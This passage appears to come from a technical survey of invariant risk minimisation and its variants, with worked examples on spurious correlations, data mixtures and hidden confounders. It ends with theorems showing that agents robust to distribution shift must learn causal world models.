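IRM therefore searches over representations instead of subsets. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that solve

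$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

The sum is the ordinary training error, and the constraint is the definition of an invariant predictor. The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for a candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier for it in each environment. With a neural network, every small change to $\Phi$ would mean a new round of training.

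Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the constraint with a penalty for the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment. They measure this distance by how far $w$ is from satisfying the normal equations, the linear equations that define a least-squares solution, because the squared distance between the coefficients can grow as $\Phi$ improves. Suppose that $\Phi$ outputs $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and that $w$ uses only $X_1$. In the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the squared distance between the coefficients is $(10/11)^2(1 + 1/c^2)$, which grows without bound as $c$ approaches zero and $\Phi$ gets closer to being right. The penalty based on the normal equations is $100c^2$, which falls smoothly to zero.

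There is still a loophole. Dividing $\Phi$ by a large number and multiplying $w$ by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty as small as one likes. They close it by fixing $w$. For linear predictors, they prove that fixing $w$ at the single number 1 doesn't exclude any invariant predictor, so $\Phi$ can output the prediction itself. The result is IRMv1, the version that people use in practice:

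$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down by a common factor would lower the error in that environment. For squared error, it equals $2\,\mathbb{E}[(\Phi - Y)\Phi]$. For the ERM rule in the linear system, it is $+0.59$ in the less noisy environment, where smaller predictions would lower the error, and $-0.59$ in the noisier one, where larger predictions would. For the stable rule, it is zero in both.

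Arjovsky and colleagues describe the weight $\lambda$ as balancing predictive power against invariance. At $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is the same as ERM. As $\lambda$ grows, the training error counts for less, and in the limit only predictors with a zero derivative in every environment remain, including the predictor that always outputs zero. Even for linear predictors with squared error, the acceptable solutions form several disconnected pieces, so the result of training can depend on where it starts.

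Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) say in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that nobody had a principled way to choose $\lambda$. They note that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRMv1 settings for their image experiment partly by performance in the test environment, which a real user can't see. Choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy on data from the training environments isn't a good substitute, because a spurious feature raises that accuracy.

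### How many environments the linear guarantee needs

Invariance across the training environments is useful only if it carries over to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it carries over in a linear setting (Theorem 9). The label is $Y = Z_1\gamma + \varepsilon$, where $Z_1$ holds the stable features and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of them. The model receives $X = (Z_1, Z_2)S$, a linear mixture of the stable features and others that may correlate with the noise. The theorem assumes that some linear map can recover $Z_1$ from $X$.

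Let $d$ be the dimension of the input and $r$ the rank of $\Phi$, which is the number of independent features it keeps. If there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments in "linear general position", a predictor of that rank that is invariant across them is invariant across all environments. General position means, roughly, that each environment differs from the others in a new direction, so that each removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions. With 100 input dimensions, a representation of rank 10 needs more than 100 environments, and one of rank 50 needs more than 52.

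Arjovsky and colleagues call this number of environments pessimistic, since two or three were enough in their experiments. They couldn't prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations.

Splitting one dataset at random does not add an environment. Both halves follow the same distribution, so the best predictor for one is also the best for the other, even if it relies on spurious features. Apart from sampling noise, the invariance constraint therefore does not rule out the predictor that ERM would choose. Collecting ten times as many photographs from the same two farms does not add an environment either.

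Splitting the data on a recorded variable can create real differences between the groups, but it can also destroy the invariance. Suppose someone divides hospital patients by whether a doctor later prescribed a certain drug. The prescription depends on the diagnosis, so the relation between the causes of the disease and the diagnosis will differ between the two groups, even if it was stable in the hospital as a whole.

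### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse what happens with fewer than the required number of environments. In their model, a label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Given the label, the stable features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_c$, the same in every environment. The $d_e$ spurious features have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which can change with the environment. The input is an invertible function of all these features, and training uses unlimited data from each environment.

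The threshold is exact if the function is linear. With more than $d_e$ environments, and barring coincidences, every linear solution that meets IRM's constraint and predicts anything ignores the spurious features. With $d_e$ or fewer environments and linearly independent means, some solution meets the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower error than the best stable predictor. IRM minimises error among the solutions that meet the constraint, so in this case its optimum relies on spurious features.

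A made-up example illustrates the construction. It has equally common classes, two background cues and a stable feature, and each cue and feature has variance 1. The stable feature has mean $y$ and on its own gives 84.1% accuracy in every environment.

| Environment | Mean of cue 1 when $y = 1$ | Mean of cue 2 when $y = 1$ | Mean of the sum | Accuracy of the sum alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 99.8% |
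| Training 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 99.8% |
| New | −3 | 1 | −2 | 7.9% |

Each cue's relation to the label changes between the two training environments, but their sum has exactly the same relation to the label in both. One classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both environments and satisfies IRM's constraint. If the training set had included the third environment, no weighting of the two cues would have satisfied it. Photographs may contain hundreds of such cues, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far fewer environments than that.

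Their threshold is easier to meet than the one in Theorem 9, because it depends on the number of spurious features instead of the number of input dimensions. Theorem 9 also doesn't connect the rank of $\Phi$ to anything that IRM minimises. It applies to predictors that are already invariant, and doesn't determine which of them training will return.

Risk extrapolation (REx), a method from Krueger and colleagues, replaces IRM's penalty with the variance of the risks across environments:

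$$\min_f \sum_e R^e(f) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

As in the linear system, REx penalises even a stable rule if the label is noisier in some environments. It doesn't solve the problem of too few environments either. In the table, the sum of the cues has the same risk in both training environments, so its penalty is zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to REx and several similar methods.

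### Nonlinear representations that switch between rules

With nonlinear features, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor by drawing a ball in the space of spurious features around the centre of each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of its examples. The predictor uses only the stable features for inputs inside the balls and follows the ERM rule, which uses all the features, for inputs outside them.

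Hardly any training example falls outside the balls, so the penalty scarcely registers the difference. When all the spurious features have variance 1, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p = \exp\left(-\tfrac{d_e}{8}\min\{\epsilon - 1,\,(\epsilon - 1)^2\}\right)$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with $p^2$. For 1,000 spurious features and $\epsilon = 1.5$, $p$ is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, so no realistic dataset would contain an example that exposes the switch.

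In an environment whose centre is far enough from all the training centres, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations there are also reversed and strong enough, it gets at least about 97.5% of its predictions wrong.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and is almost optimal under the IRMv1 objective. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds it, and a network would have to learn a rather odd function. Kamath and colleagues add that the example depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation encode where the training data lie. Overlap would make such a predictor easier to detect. But Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered the whole range of spurious features, ERM should do just as well as IRM, leaving little reason to use IRM.

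### What the practical penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found a problem with IRMv1 itself, which additional environments may not remove. They reduce the coloured-digit test to inputs and labels that are $+1$ or $-1$. The stable input $X_1$, which stands for the digit, disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The spurious input $X_2$, which stands for the colour, disagrees with the label with probability $\beta$, which varies across environments.

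On the version that Arjovsky and colleagues used, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta$ at 0.1 and 0.2 in training, a strict form of IRMv1 finds the right predictor. Kamath and colleagues then set $\alpha = 0.1$ and trained at $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The stable input is now the better signal in both environments, which should make the task easier. The table gives each predictor's output for two inputs and its loss, which is half the mean squared error:

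| Predictor | Output for $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 1$ | Output for $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = -1$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.25$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda \to \infty$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends more on the colour than ERM does, and this dependence increases steadily as $\lambda$ rises from zero. Increasing the penalty, which is meant to make the model more invariant, therefore makes it less so.

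Exact IRM requires every output to match the average label among the examples that receive it. IRMv1 checks only one number per environment, and mismatches can cancel within that number. At $\beta = 0.2$, the faulty predictor outputs 0.96 where the average label is 0.95, and 0.29 where the average label is 0.38. The overestimate is smaller but affects more examples and larger outputs, so the two mismatches' contributions sum to zero.

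Other values of $\beta$ don't reveal the error, because this sum is linear in $\beta$, so a predictor that makes it zero at two values makes it zero at all of them. IRMv1 then selects whichever of the correct and faulty predictors has the lower training loss, which is the correct one only if the average $\beta$ in training lies between about 0.29 and 0.71.

This matters less when the predictors are used only to classify, because all three give the same sign as $X_1$ and differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these probabilities, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM. Still, the example shows that increasing $\lambda$ does not always bring IRMv1 closer to the constraint it is meant to approximate.

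Sampling noise is a separate problem. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and three values of $\beta$ in training, both exact IRM and the strict form of IRMv1 find a useful invariant predictor. When Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities by half a percentage point or less, as a finite sample might, the strict form of IRMv1 instead returned the predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ is less sensitive to such noise. More examples per environment reduce the noise and so allow a larger $\lambda$, but they don't make up for missing environments.

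### Changing the penalty: IRM games and MRI

REx would penalise the faulty predictor in the table because that predictor's loss differs between the two training environments, while the exact IRM solution has the same loss in both. Two other methods change the condition that IRMv1 checks.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) give each environment its own classifier and predict with the average of these classifiers. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each time to lower the averaged classifier's error in the environment whose classifier is being adjusted. At a Nash equilibrium, changing any one classifier alone would not lower the error in its own environment.

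The equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors if sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Suppose a classifier $w'$ does better than the average in one of $m$ environments. Changing that environment's own classifier to $m w'$ minus the sum of the others would make the average equal to $w'$. At an equilibrium no such improvement exists, so the average is optimal in every environment. The argument works for nonlinear classifiers, so it avoids the gap between IRM and IRMv1.

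No theorem guarantees that taking turns leads to an equilibrium. On coloured pictures of clothing, the training accuracy oscillated between about 88%, when the average relied on colour, and 75%, when it mostly didn't. Ahuja and colleagues stop training once the oscillations are stable and the accuracy drops below a threshold, which they set by inspecting the accuracy curve. That requires knowing that the less accurate state is the better one. On pictures with planted patches of noise, a version of the game reached 62.0% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs, against 63.9% and 10.9 points for IRMv1, so its results were more consistent but not more accurate on average. The game has the same solutions as exact IRM, so it has the same problem when there are too few environments. For example, the sum of the two background cues would be an equilibrium.

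Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference of 2022, propose a method called MRI. They trace IRMv1's failure to the way it compares environments. For squared error, its condition on the output $o$ is $\mathbb{E}_e[oY] = \mathbb{E}_e[o^2]$. Both sides can change from one environment to the next, so satisfying the condition in each of them doesn't tie the environments to one another. The practical version of MRI compares them directly:

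$$\mathbb{E}_{e}[oY] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[oY]$$

The faulty predictor in the table fails this test, with 0.70 in one training environment and 0.67 in the other.

For linear predictors, a short proof shows when MRI discards spurious features. The output is $w_i^\top z_i + w_s^\top z_s$, where $z_i$ are the stable features and $z_s$ the spurious ones. If $\mathbb{E}[z_i Y]$ is the same in every environment, MRI's condition requires $w_s^\top\mathbb{E}_e[z_s Y]$ to be the same in every environment too. With more environments than spurious features, and barring coincidences, this holds only if $w_s = 0$. The proof doesn't need the normal distributions that Rosenfeld and colleagues assume. The set of acceptable linear predictors is also convex, so training has no false minima.

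MRI makes a stronger assumption about the data, that both the frequency of the labels and the distribution of the stable features are constant across environments. In the linear system with $X_1$ and $X_2$, $\mathbb{E}[X_1 Y]$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so MRI would reject the stable rule. MRI is better suited to environments that differ in lighting than to clinics that differ in how common a disease is.

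IRMv1 performs poorly partly because of how it is optimised. Huh and Baidya made images from two overlapping wave patterns, one with a stable relation to the label and one without. With the usual penalty, IRMv1 reached 52% test accuracy, little better than chance. The augmented Lagrangian, a more careful way of enforcing constraints, raised this to 77%. MRI reached 85% with the penalty and 86% with the augmented Lagrangian, and a model trained without the spurious correlation also reached 86%. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, two collections of natural photographs, neither IRMv1 nor MRI improved significantly on ERM. Huh and Baidya suggest that the environments in those collections overlap too little.

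A model can also be accurate without being invariant. On one set of coloured digits, IRMv1 and MRI had similar test accuracy (91% and 90%), but IRMv1 had a higher log loss (0.47, compared with 0.29 for MRI).

### Choosing among several invariant predictors

Exact IRM can also select a poor predictor even when it has found all the right invariances. Kamath and colleagues describe a problem with two inputs that each take the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. Both rules are therefore invariant, and no invariant predictor uses both inputs.

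The environments differ in a number $\theta$, which controls how often $X_2$ is zero, in which case it gives no information about the label. The rule based on $X_1$ always has a loss of 0.47, while the rule based on $X_2$ has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the rule based on $X_2$. In other environments, $\theta$ can approach $1/3$, and the loss of that rule then approaches 0.50. The difference in loss is small here, but adding training environments with negative $\theta$ would never correct the choice.

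A stricter definition would fix this case by requiring the joint distribution of the label and the representation to be the same in every environment. Only the rule based on $X_1$ would qualify. But no predictor can satisfy that definition when label frequencies differ between environments. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what we know about future environments.

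More encouragingly, they also prove that almost any two environments are enough to identify every predictor that is exactly invariant across the whole family. The result assumes that inputs and labels take finitely many values and that the probabilities are analytic functions of some parameter, a strong form of smoothness. It is compatible with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues because finitely many input values can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so a false invariance would have to arise by coincidence. With continuous features, one can adjust the weights until a false invariance appears, as in the sum of the two cues. The proof for the weaker condition in IRMv1 requires a continuum of training environments.

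### When the causes themselves change their effect

All these methods assume that some sufficiently informative relation is the same in every environment. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, consider a label that follows

$$Y = X_1 + c_e X_2 + \varepsilon$$

where $c_e$ is $+1$ in some environments and $-1$ in others. A third input is an effect of the label. IRM keeps only $X_1$. It correctly discards the effect, but it also discards $X_2$, a direct cause that carries as much information as $X_1$. If one knows the sign of $c_e$, one can apply IRM separately to the environments that share it and keep both causes.

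Partial invariance generalises invariant risk minimisation by requiring the predictor to be invariant only across training environments that resemble the one where people will use it. One variant trains on those environments alone. Another minimises error over all the training data but applies the invariance penalty only to those environments.

The method needs outside information, such as dates, about which environments are similar. Without it, the search for the right group grows exponentially with the number of environments. Smaller groups make more features usable but protect less against spurious ones, because there are fewer environments to rule them out.

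Choraria and colleagues tested it on house prices, treating each decade of construction as an environment. They trained linear models on houses built before 1970 and predicted the prices of those built from 1970 to 2010:

| Method | Construction years in training | Average squared error | Error in the worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
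| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| Partial invariance, recent decades only | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |
| Partial invariance, all decades in the error term | 1910–1970 (penalty on 1930–1970) | 0.490 | 1.035 |

IRM did worse than ERM, as one would expect if the effect of a house's features on its price drifts over time. Both methods had higher error with the larger training set. Leaving out the two oldest decades cut the average error by 0.095 for IRM and 0.044 for ERM, which left their errors almost equal. The invariance penalty made a clearer difference in the worst decade.

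The evidence from the other tests is weaker. On photographs of cats and dogs in different surroundings, average accuracy was 73.5% with partial invariance, 67.0% with IRM and 62.4% with ERM, but each figure comes from three runs per setting, and individual settings had standard deviations of up to 31 points. On a task of labelling terms in scientific texts, all ERM, IRM and partial-invariance models scored between 79.5% and 81.2%, and differences that small could be noise.

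## Which kinds of added data can change what a model learns

With unlimited training examples and a flexible enough model, ERM learns the exact probability of each label given each input in the pooled data. More examples from the same mixture can't change those probabilities. Data from a new environment can, but only by changing the mixture, because ERM ignores where each example came from.

In the usual coloured-digit test, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere, while colour agrees 85% of the time in an equal pool of the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. If a share $w$ of the pool comes from that reversed environment, colour agrees with the label in $0.85 - 0.75w$ of the pool:

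| Share of reversed pictures | Colour agrees with the label | What decides the predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | Colour |
| 10% | 77.5% | Colour |
| 20% | 70% | Shape |
| 47% | 50% | Shape (colour doesn't affect the probabilities either) |
| 90% | 17.5% | Colour, read the opposite way |

The model classifies by shape when reversed pictures make up between about 13% and 80% of the pool. Outside that range, it classifies by colour, even though the training set still contains all three environments.

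Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) point out, in a remark on one of their theorems in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which introduced REx, that the ERM solution depends on how much data comes from each environment, even if the training data include every possible intervention on the inputs. For example, ERM still learns to use colour if all but a vanishing fraction of the data comes from the two usual training environments.

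### A condition the model cannot see

For coloured digits, the right mixture makes the model ignore colour. Sometimes no mixture gives the right answer everywhere. Sceptics of the idea that larger training sets alone make models robust have illustrated this with ice cream. Their argument has four premises:

1. Of the people wearing shorts, 90% buy ice cream when it is sunny and 25% when it isn't.
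2. The share of shorts-wearers who are in the sun differs between places.
3. The model sees the shorts, but neither the weather nor the place.
4. ERM gives one answer for each input.

If 80% of shorts-wearers in one place are in the sun, the probability that someone in shorts buys ice cream is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 77\%$. If only 20% are in the sun in another place, it is 38%. A model trained on equal numbers of shorts-wearers from both places estimates 57.5%, which is 19.5 percentage points too low for the sunnier place and 19.5 too high for the cloudier one. Because this estimate is above 50%, the model predicts a purchase for everyone in shorts. In the cloudier place, that prediction is right 38% of the time, while always predicting "no ice cream" would be right 62% of the time.

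For the model to be accurate in the place where people will use it, the pool needs the same share of sun among shorts-wearers as that place, or the place needs to be one of the model's inputs. Including some data from that place isn't enough. If the cloudier place supplies a tenth of the shorts-wearers in the pool, the model gives a 73% chance of sun, almost twice the correct figure there.

The two cases should be weighted by the share of shorts-wearers who are in the sun, $P(\text{sun} \mid \text{shorts})$, rather than the share of sunny days, $P(\text{sun})$. These differ because people wear shorts more often in good weather. Suppose that half the days are sunny and that people are twice as likely to wear shorts on those days. Two thirds of shorts-wearers are then in the sun, so the answer is 68%, whereas weighting by sunny days gives 57.5%. In a place with the same habits where only a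 fifth of the days are sunny, the answer is 47%. The argument still holds with the correct weight, because that weight also varies with the climate. It also changes if people start to dress differently in the same weather.

If the weather is the only common cause of shorts and ice cream, weighting by sunny days gives the share of people who would buy ice cream if someone put everyone in shorts regardless of the weather. The effect of the shorts is the difference between that share and the share who would buy it if nobody wore shorts, and it is probably close to zero. A seller who hands out shorts to increase sales needs to know this effect, and a good forecast of who buys ice cream doesn't provide it.

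The argument applies only when the inputs do not fully determine the label. If they did, $P(Y \mid X)$ would be the same in both places, and data from more places would add inputs that the old set lacked.

### Inferring the condition from other inputs

The third premise is the easiest to question. A photograph of someone in shorts may also show sunglasses, hard shadows or a wet pavement, and a neural network can combine such clues into an estimate of the weather without having a variable called "sun". In an illustrative calculation, each clue is right about the weather 90% of the time, in both places and independently of the other clues:

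| What the model sees | Correct answer, sunnier place | Correct answer, cloudier place | Answer from an equal pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorts only | 77% | 38% | 57.5% |
| Shorts and one clue of sun | 88% | 70% | 83.5% |
| Shorts and three clues of sun | 90.0% | 89.6% | 89.9% |

With one clue, the gap between the places falls from 39 points to 18, and with three clues that agree, it almost disappears. As with the cow on the beach, a concept shift for a single feature is close to a covariate shift for the full input, so diverse data now help. Data from places that are always sunny include nobody wearing shorts under clouds. Adding a cloudy place teaches the model the 25% figure, which then applies everywhere.

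Hidden conditions in text often leave similar traces. The website a passage came from affects which words are likely to follow, and a model that isn't given the address can often infer the site from the style. Some conditions leave fewer traces. For example, code may contain no sign of the memory limit of the computer it was written for.

The sceptics reply that training on a fixed dataset can produce a model with hypothesised hidden variables, but can never show which variables, or which values, are correct without environment labels or experiments. Gregor Mendel, for example, used experiments in crossing plants to infer hereditary factors he couldn't see.

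This reply is persuasive for interventions but much less so for prediction. A network that forecasts ice cream sales needs inputs that carry information about the weather, but it doesn't have to identify the weather as the cause. If it infers the weather from sunglasses, though, and people start wearing them indoors as a fashion, its estimate of the weather goes wrong and the concept shift returns. Recording more variables therefore helps when those variables have the same relation to the hidden condition in every environment.

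### Compression and stated causal facts

A second objection is based on compression. A model with a lower log loss can encode its data in fewer bits, and accidental patterns compress the data only a little, so a better compressor should discard them in favour of the true causal structure. This holds if the model's data include sunshine and shorts have no effect of their own, because shorts then add nothing to the prediction and a rule about them saves no bits.

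This doesn't work if the data doesn't record whether it was sunny. Suppose that half the people in a dataset wear shorts, and that 57.5% of them buy ice cream, compared with 38% of the others. Using shorts to predict who buys ice cream saves about 0.028 bits per person, or 28,000 bits for a million people. That is far more than it takes to write the rule down, so a good compressor keeps the rule.

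Text also contains explicit causal knowledge. Books explain that the moon causes tides and that correlation isn't causation, and people learn most of their science by reading, without running experiments. A model trained on such text might apply the same knowledge when predicting the result of an action. The sceptics accept that models will learn to imitate human discussion of causes and that this takes some causal reasoning, but they doubt that the reasoning will be robust. They also say it is still unclear when a model uses a fact stated in one document to make predictions about another.

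Such knowledge would not change the ice cream forecast. A meteorologist who understood the whole situation, but had only the shorts and the make-up of the pool to go on, would also have to answer 57.5%. The knowledge matters for the seller's question about handing out shorts. A model can therefore learn both the causal relation and the correlation, and reach the lowest possible training loss by using each where it applies. A wrong forecast in a new climate may come from missing information rather than from having learned the wrong causes, so the sceptics' conclusion that ERM can never learn a model free of causal confusion is too strong. But a model that has learned the causal relation may still not use it, as with the Waterbirds networks that recognised the bird but classified by the background.

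Another proposal is to keep training the model on new data after people start using it. In the cloudier place, the model's answer would move from 57.5% to 38%, the correct figure there. The sceptics point out that the model would then have learned the local correlation and would be wrong again after the next change. Continued training can keep a forecast accurate if conditions change slowly enough, but it doesn't make the model rely less on the shorts.

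### Larger differences between training environments

In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) argue that ERM sometimes does as well as methods designed for invariance because larger shifts between training environments bring the ERM solution closer to an invariant predictor.

They start from a linear system much like the one with $X_1$ and $X_2$, in which a noisier spurious feature gets less weight. In their simulations, the label's noise has variance 1 and each environment has 10,000 examples. The variance $c$ of the spurious feature's noise takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in one dataset and every whole number from 1 to 30 in the other. The model fitted to the second dataset is closer to the true one.

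With equal amounts of data from each environment, the pooled weight on the spurious feature is $1/(1+\bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the average of $c$. This weight is 1/3 for the first dataset and about 0.06 for the second. A single environment with $c = 15.5$ would give the same 0.06 without any shift. The weight is lower in the second dataset because the spurious feature is noisier on average, and the variation between environments has no further effect.

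Zheng and Teng also derive a bound for $E$ environments, each with its own correct labelling function. They measure shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and let $\alpha$ be an upper limit on the divergence between any two of the environments. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of environments in which an estimated function is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is supposed to be at most

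$$1 - \frac{\alpha + \log 2}{\log(E-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}}, \qquad \text{provided that } \alpha \le \log\frac{E-1}{2}$$

The bound falls as $\alpha$ rises, which they interpret as a benefit of larger shifts. But $\alpha$ is only an upper limit on the shift, so identical environments satisfy the condition for any permitted $\alpha$, including the largest. They also state the theorem for any estimate, however obtained, which can't be literally true. For 101 environments, the largest permitted $\alpha$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 12%, and a function that gives the opposite of the correct answer in every environment would violate it.

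The coloured-digit experiments are more informative. The colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in the first training environment, and either 20% or 50% of the time in the second.

| Disagreement in training | ERM, 10% environment | ERM, test environment | IRM, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 83.6% | 28.3% | 15.2% |
| 10% and 50% | 76.3% | 49.5% | 57.4% |

The wider gap raised ERM's test accuracy by 21 points but lowered its accuracy by 7 points in the environment where colour is most useful. It also made ERM rely less on colour. When Zheng and Teng swapped the colours of the pictures from that environment, ERM's accuracy dropped by 33 points after training with the wide gap, compared with 55 points after training with the narrow one.

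These experiments change two things at once, because widening the gap also lowers the agreement between colour and label in the pool, from 85% to 70%. Two environments with 30% disagreement each would have no shift between them, but their pooled distribution would be identical to that of the environments with 10% and 50%. The degree of shift can affect ERM only through the pool, so with unlimited data ERM would learn the same model from both pairs. IRM also uses the environment labels, and a larger difference between environments gives its penalty a stronger signal.

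When colour agrees with the label in 70% of the pool, an ideal learner would follow the shape and score 75% in the test environment. ERM scored only 49.5%, probably because networks learn the shapes imperfectly. Networks trained on grey digits scored about 65%, so colour may still have been the more reliable signal.

### What an agent needs to know to adapt

Unlike an invariant predictor, which uses one rule everywhere, an agent may change its rule when conditions change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what such an agent has to know about its environment. They measure its performance by regret, which is the expected utility of the best policy for an environment minus that of the agent's policy. Ignoring an unstable feature isn't enough to keep regret low. In the worn-sensor example, the stable rule has a regret of about 4.5 at $v = 12$, because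 a rule refitted to those conditions would do better.

The environment is a causal Bayesian network, a graph showing which variables cause which, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision that doesn't affect them. A local intervention changes the value of one variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the others, for instance by holding it constant or reversing it. The shifts considered are all local interventions and all random mixtures of them, and the agent knows which shift has occurred.

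Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent acts optimally under all these shifts, one can reconstruct from its policy the full causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences its utility. If the agent has a small regret $\delta$ instead, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model, which may lack weak causal links and has errors in the probabilities that grow linearly in $\delta$. They also prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

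The theorems assume that the best policy depends on the environment, and they hold for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average, so no decision depends on it.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that a seller gains 1 by opening a stall if the next passer-by wants ice cream and loses 1 otherwise, while staying at home yields 0. An observer announces a shift: with probability $q$ the weather will be sunny, and otherwise the passer-by won't want any. If $P$ is the probability that someone wants ice cream in the sun, the expected gain from opening is

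$$q(2P - 1) - (1 - q) = 2Pq - 1$$

An optimal seller opens the stall once $q$ exceeds $1/(2P)$. If the seller switches at $q = 5/9$, the observer can conclude that $P = 0.9$ without seeing a customer. A seller with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch early or late, so the observer's estimate lies between 0.86 and 0.95. Repeating the procedure with shorts in place of sun would show whether putting shorts on people makes them want ice cream.

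The observer recovers relations between variables that the agent never sees, using only the agent's decisions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To assess their risks well without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorems assume an agent that already has low regret under a large set of shifts, and don't show how training might produce one. Richens and Everitt note that training across many environments rewards an agent for learning a causal model, but may not be enough for it to learn one. If the data don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it.

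In general, one cannot tell from the joint distribution of a feature $X$ and a label $Y$ whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$, however many examples one has. A learner would need to know the causal direction to adapt to known shifts in both variables, so no algorithm can do this from ordinary labelled data without further assumptions. Unlabelled inputs from a shifted environment can in principle determine the direction, because if an intervention on $Y$ changes the distribution of $X$, then $Y$ is a cause of $X$.

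The theorems also establish little about an agent that is robust to only a few shifts. Richens and Everitt expect such an agent to have partial causal knowledge, but don't prove it. Being able to extract a causal model from an agent's decisions doesn't mean that the agent contains anything resembling a graph.

### Extensions to acting agents and unknown environments

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) drop the assumption that an agent's decisions leave its environment unchanged. They prove a similar result for agents such as a factory robot, which moves around and transforms the products it works on.

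*General agents contain world models* (2025) considers an agent that pursues many goals in one fixed environment. An agent that handles sufficiently varied goals over several steps must have learned how its actions change the environment, but an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without learning this. The paper suggests that adapting to new environments and adapting to new tasks require different degrees of causal knowledge.

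Those results require good performance in the worst case. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret, where regret is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. It also allows agents that choose at random. Before trying an action $n$ times, an agent bets either that a given outcome will occur at most $k$ times or that it will occur more often. The values of $k$ at which the agent switches bets reveal its estimate of the outcome's probability. With $n = 1{,}000$ and an average regret of 2%, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most about 9 percentage points. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Adding an environment in which the old behaviour still works well therefore creates no pressure to learn anything new.

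In all these settings the agent knows which environment it is in or always faces the same one. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that is not told its environment and has to infer it from what has happened so far. Suppose two environments lead the agent to the same situation but call for different actions there. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at that point must differ between them.

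Yamin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the difference. If every near-optimal agent is certain to reach the situation, a wrong action there loses 1 unit, discounting is negligible, and the agent loses at most 0.1 units overall in each environment, then the total variation distance between the two distributions of memories is at least 0.8. If both environments were equally likely beforehand, an observer who saw only the agent's memory could name the correct one at least 90% of the time. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how a planner can deliberately track which environment it is in, by keeping a joint probability distribution over the current state and the possible environments.

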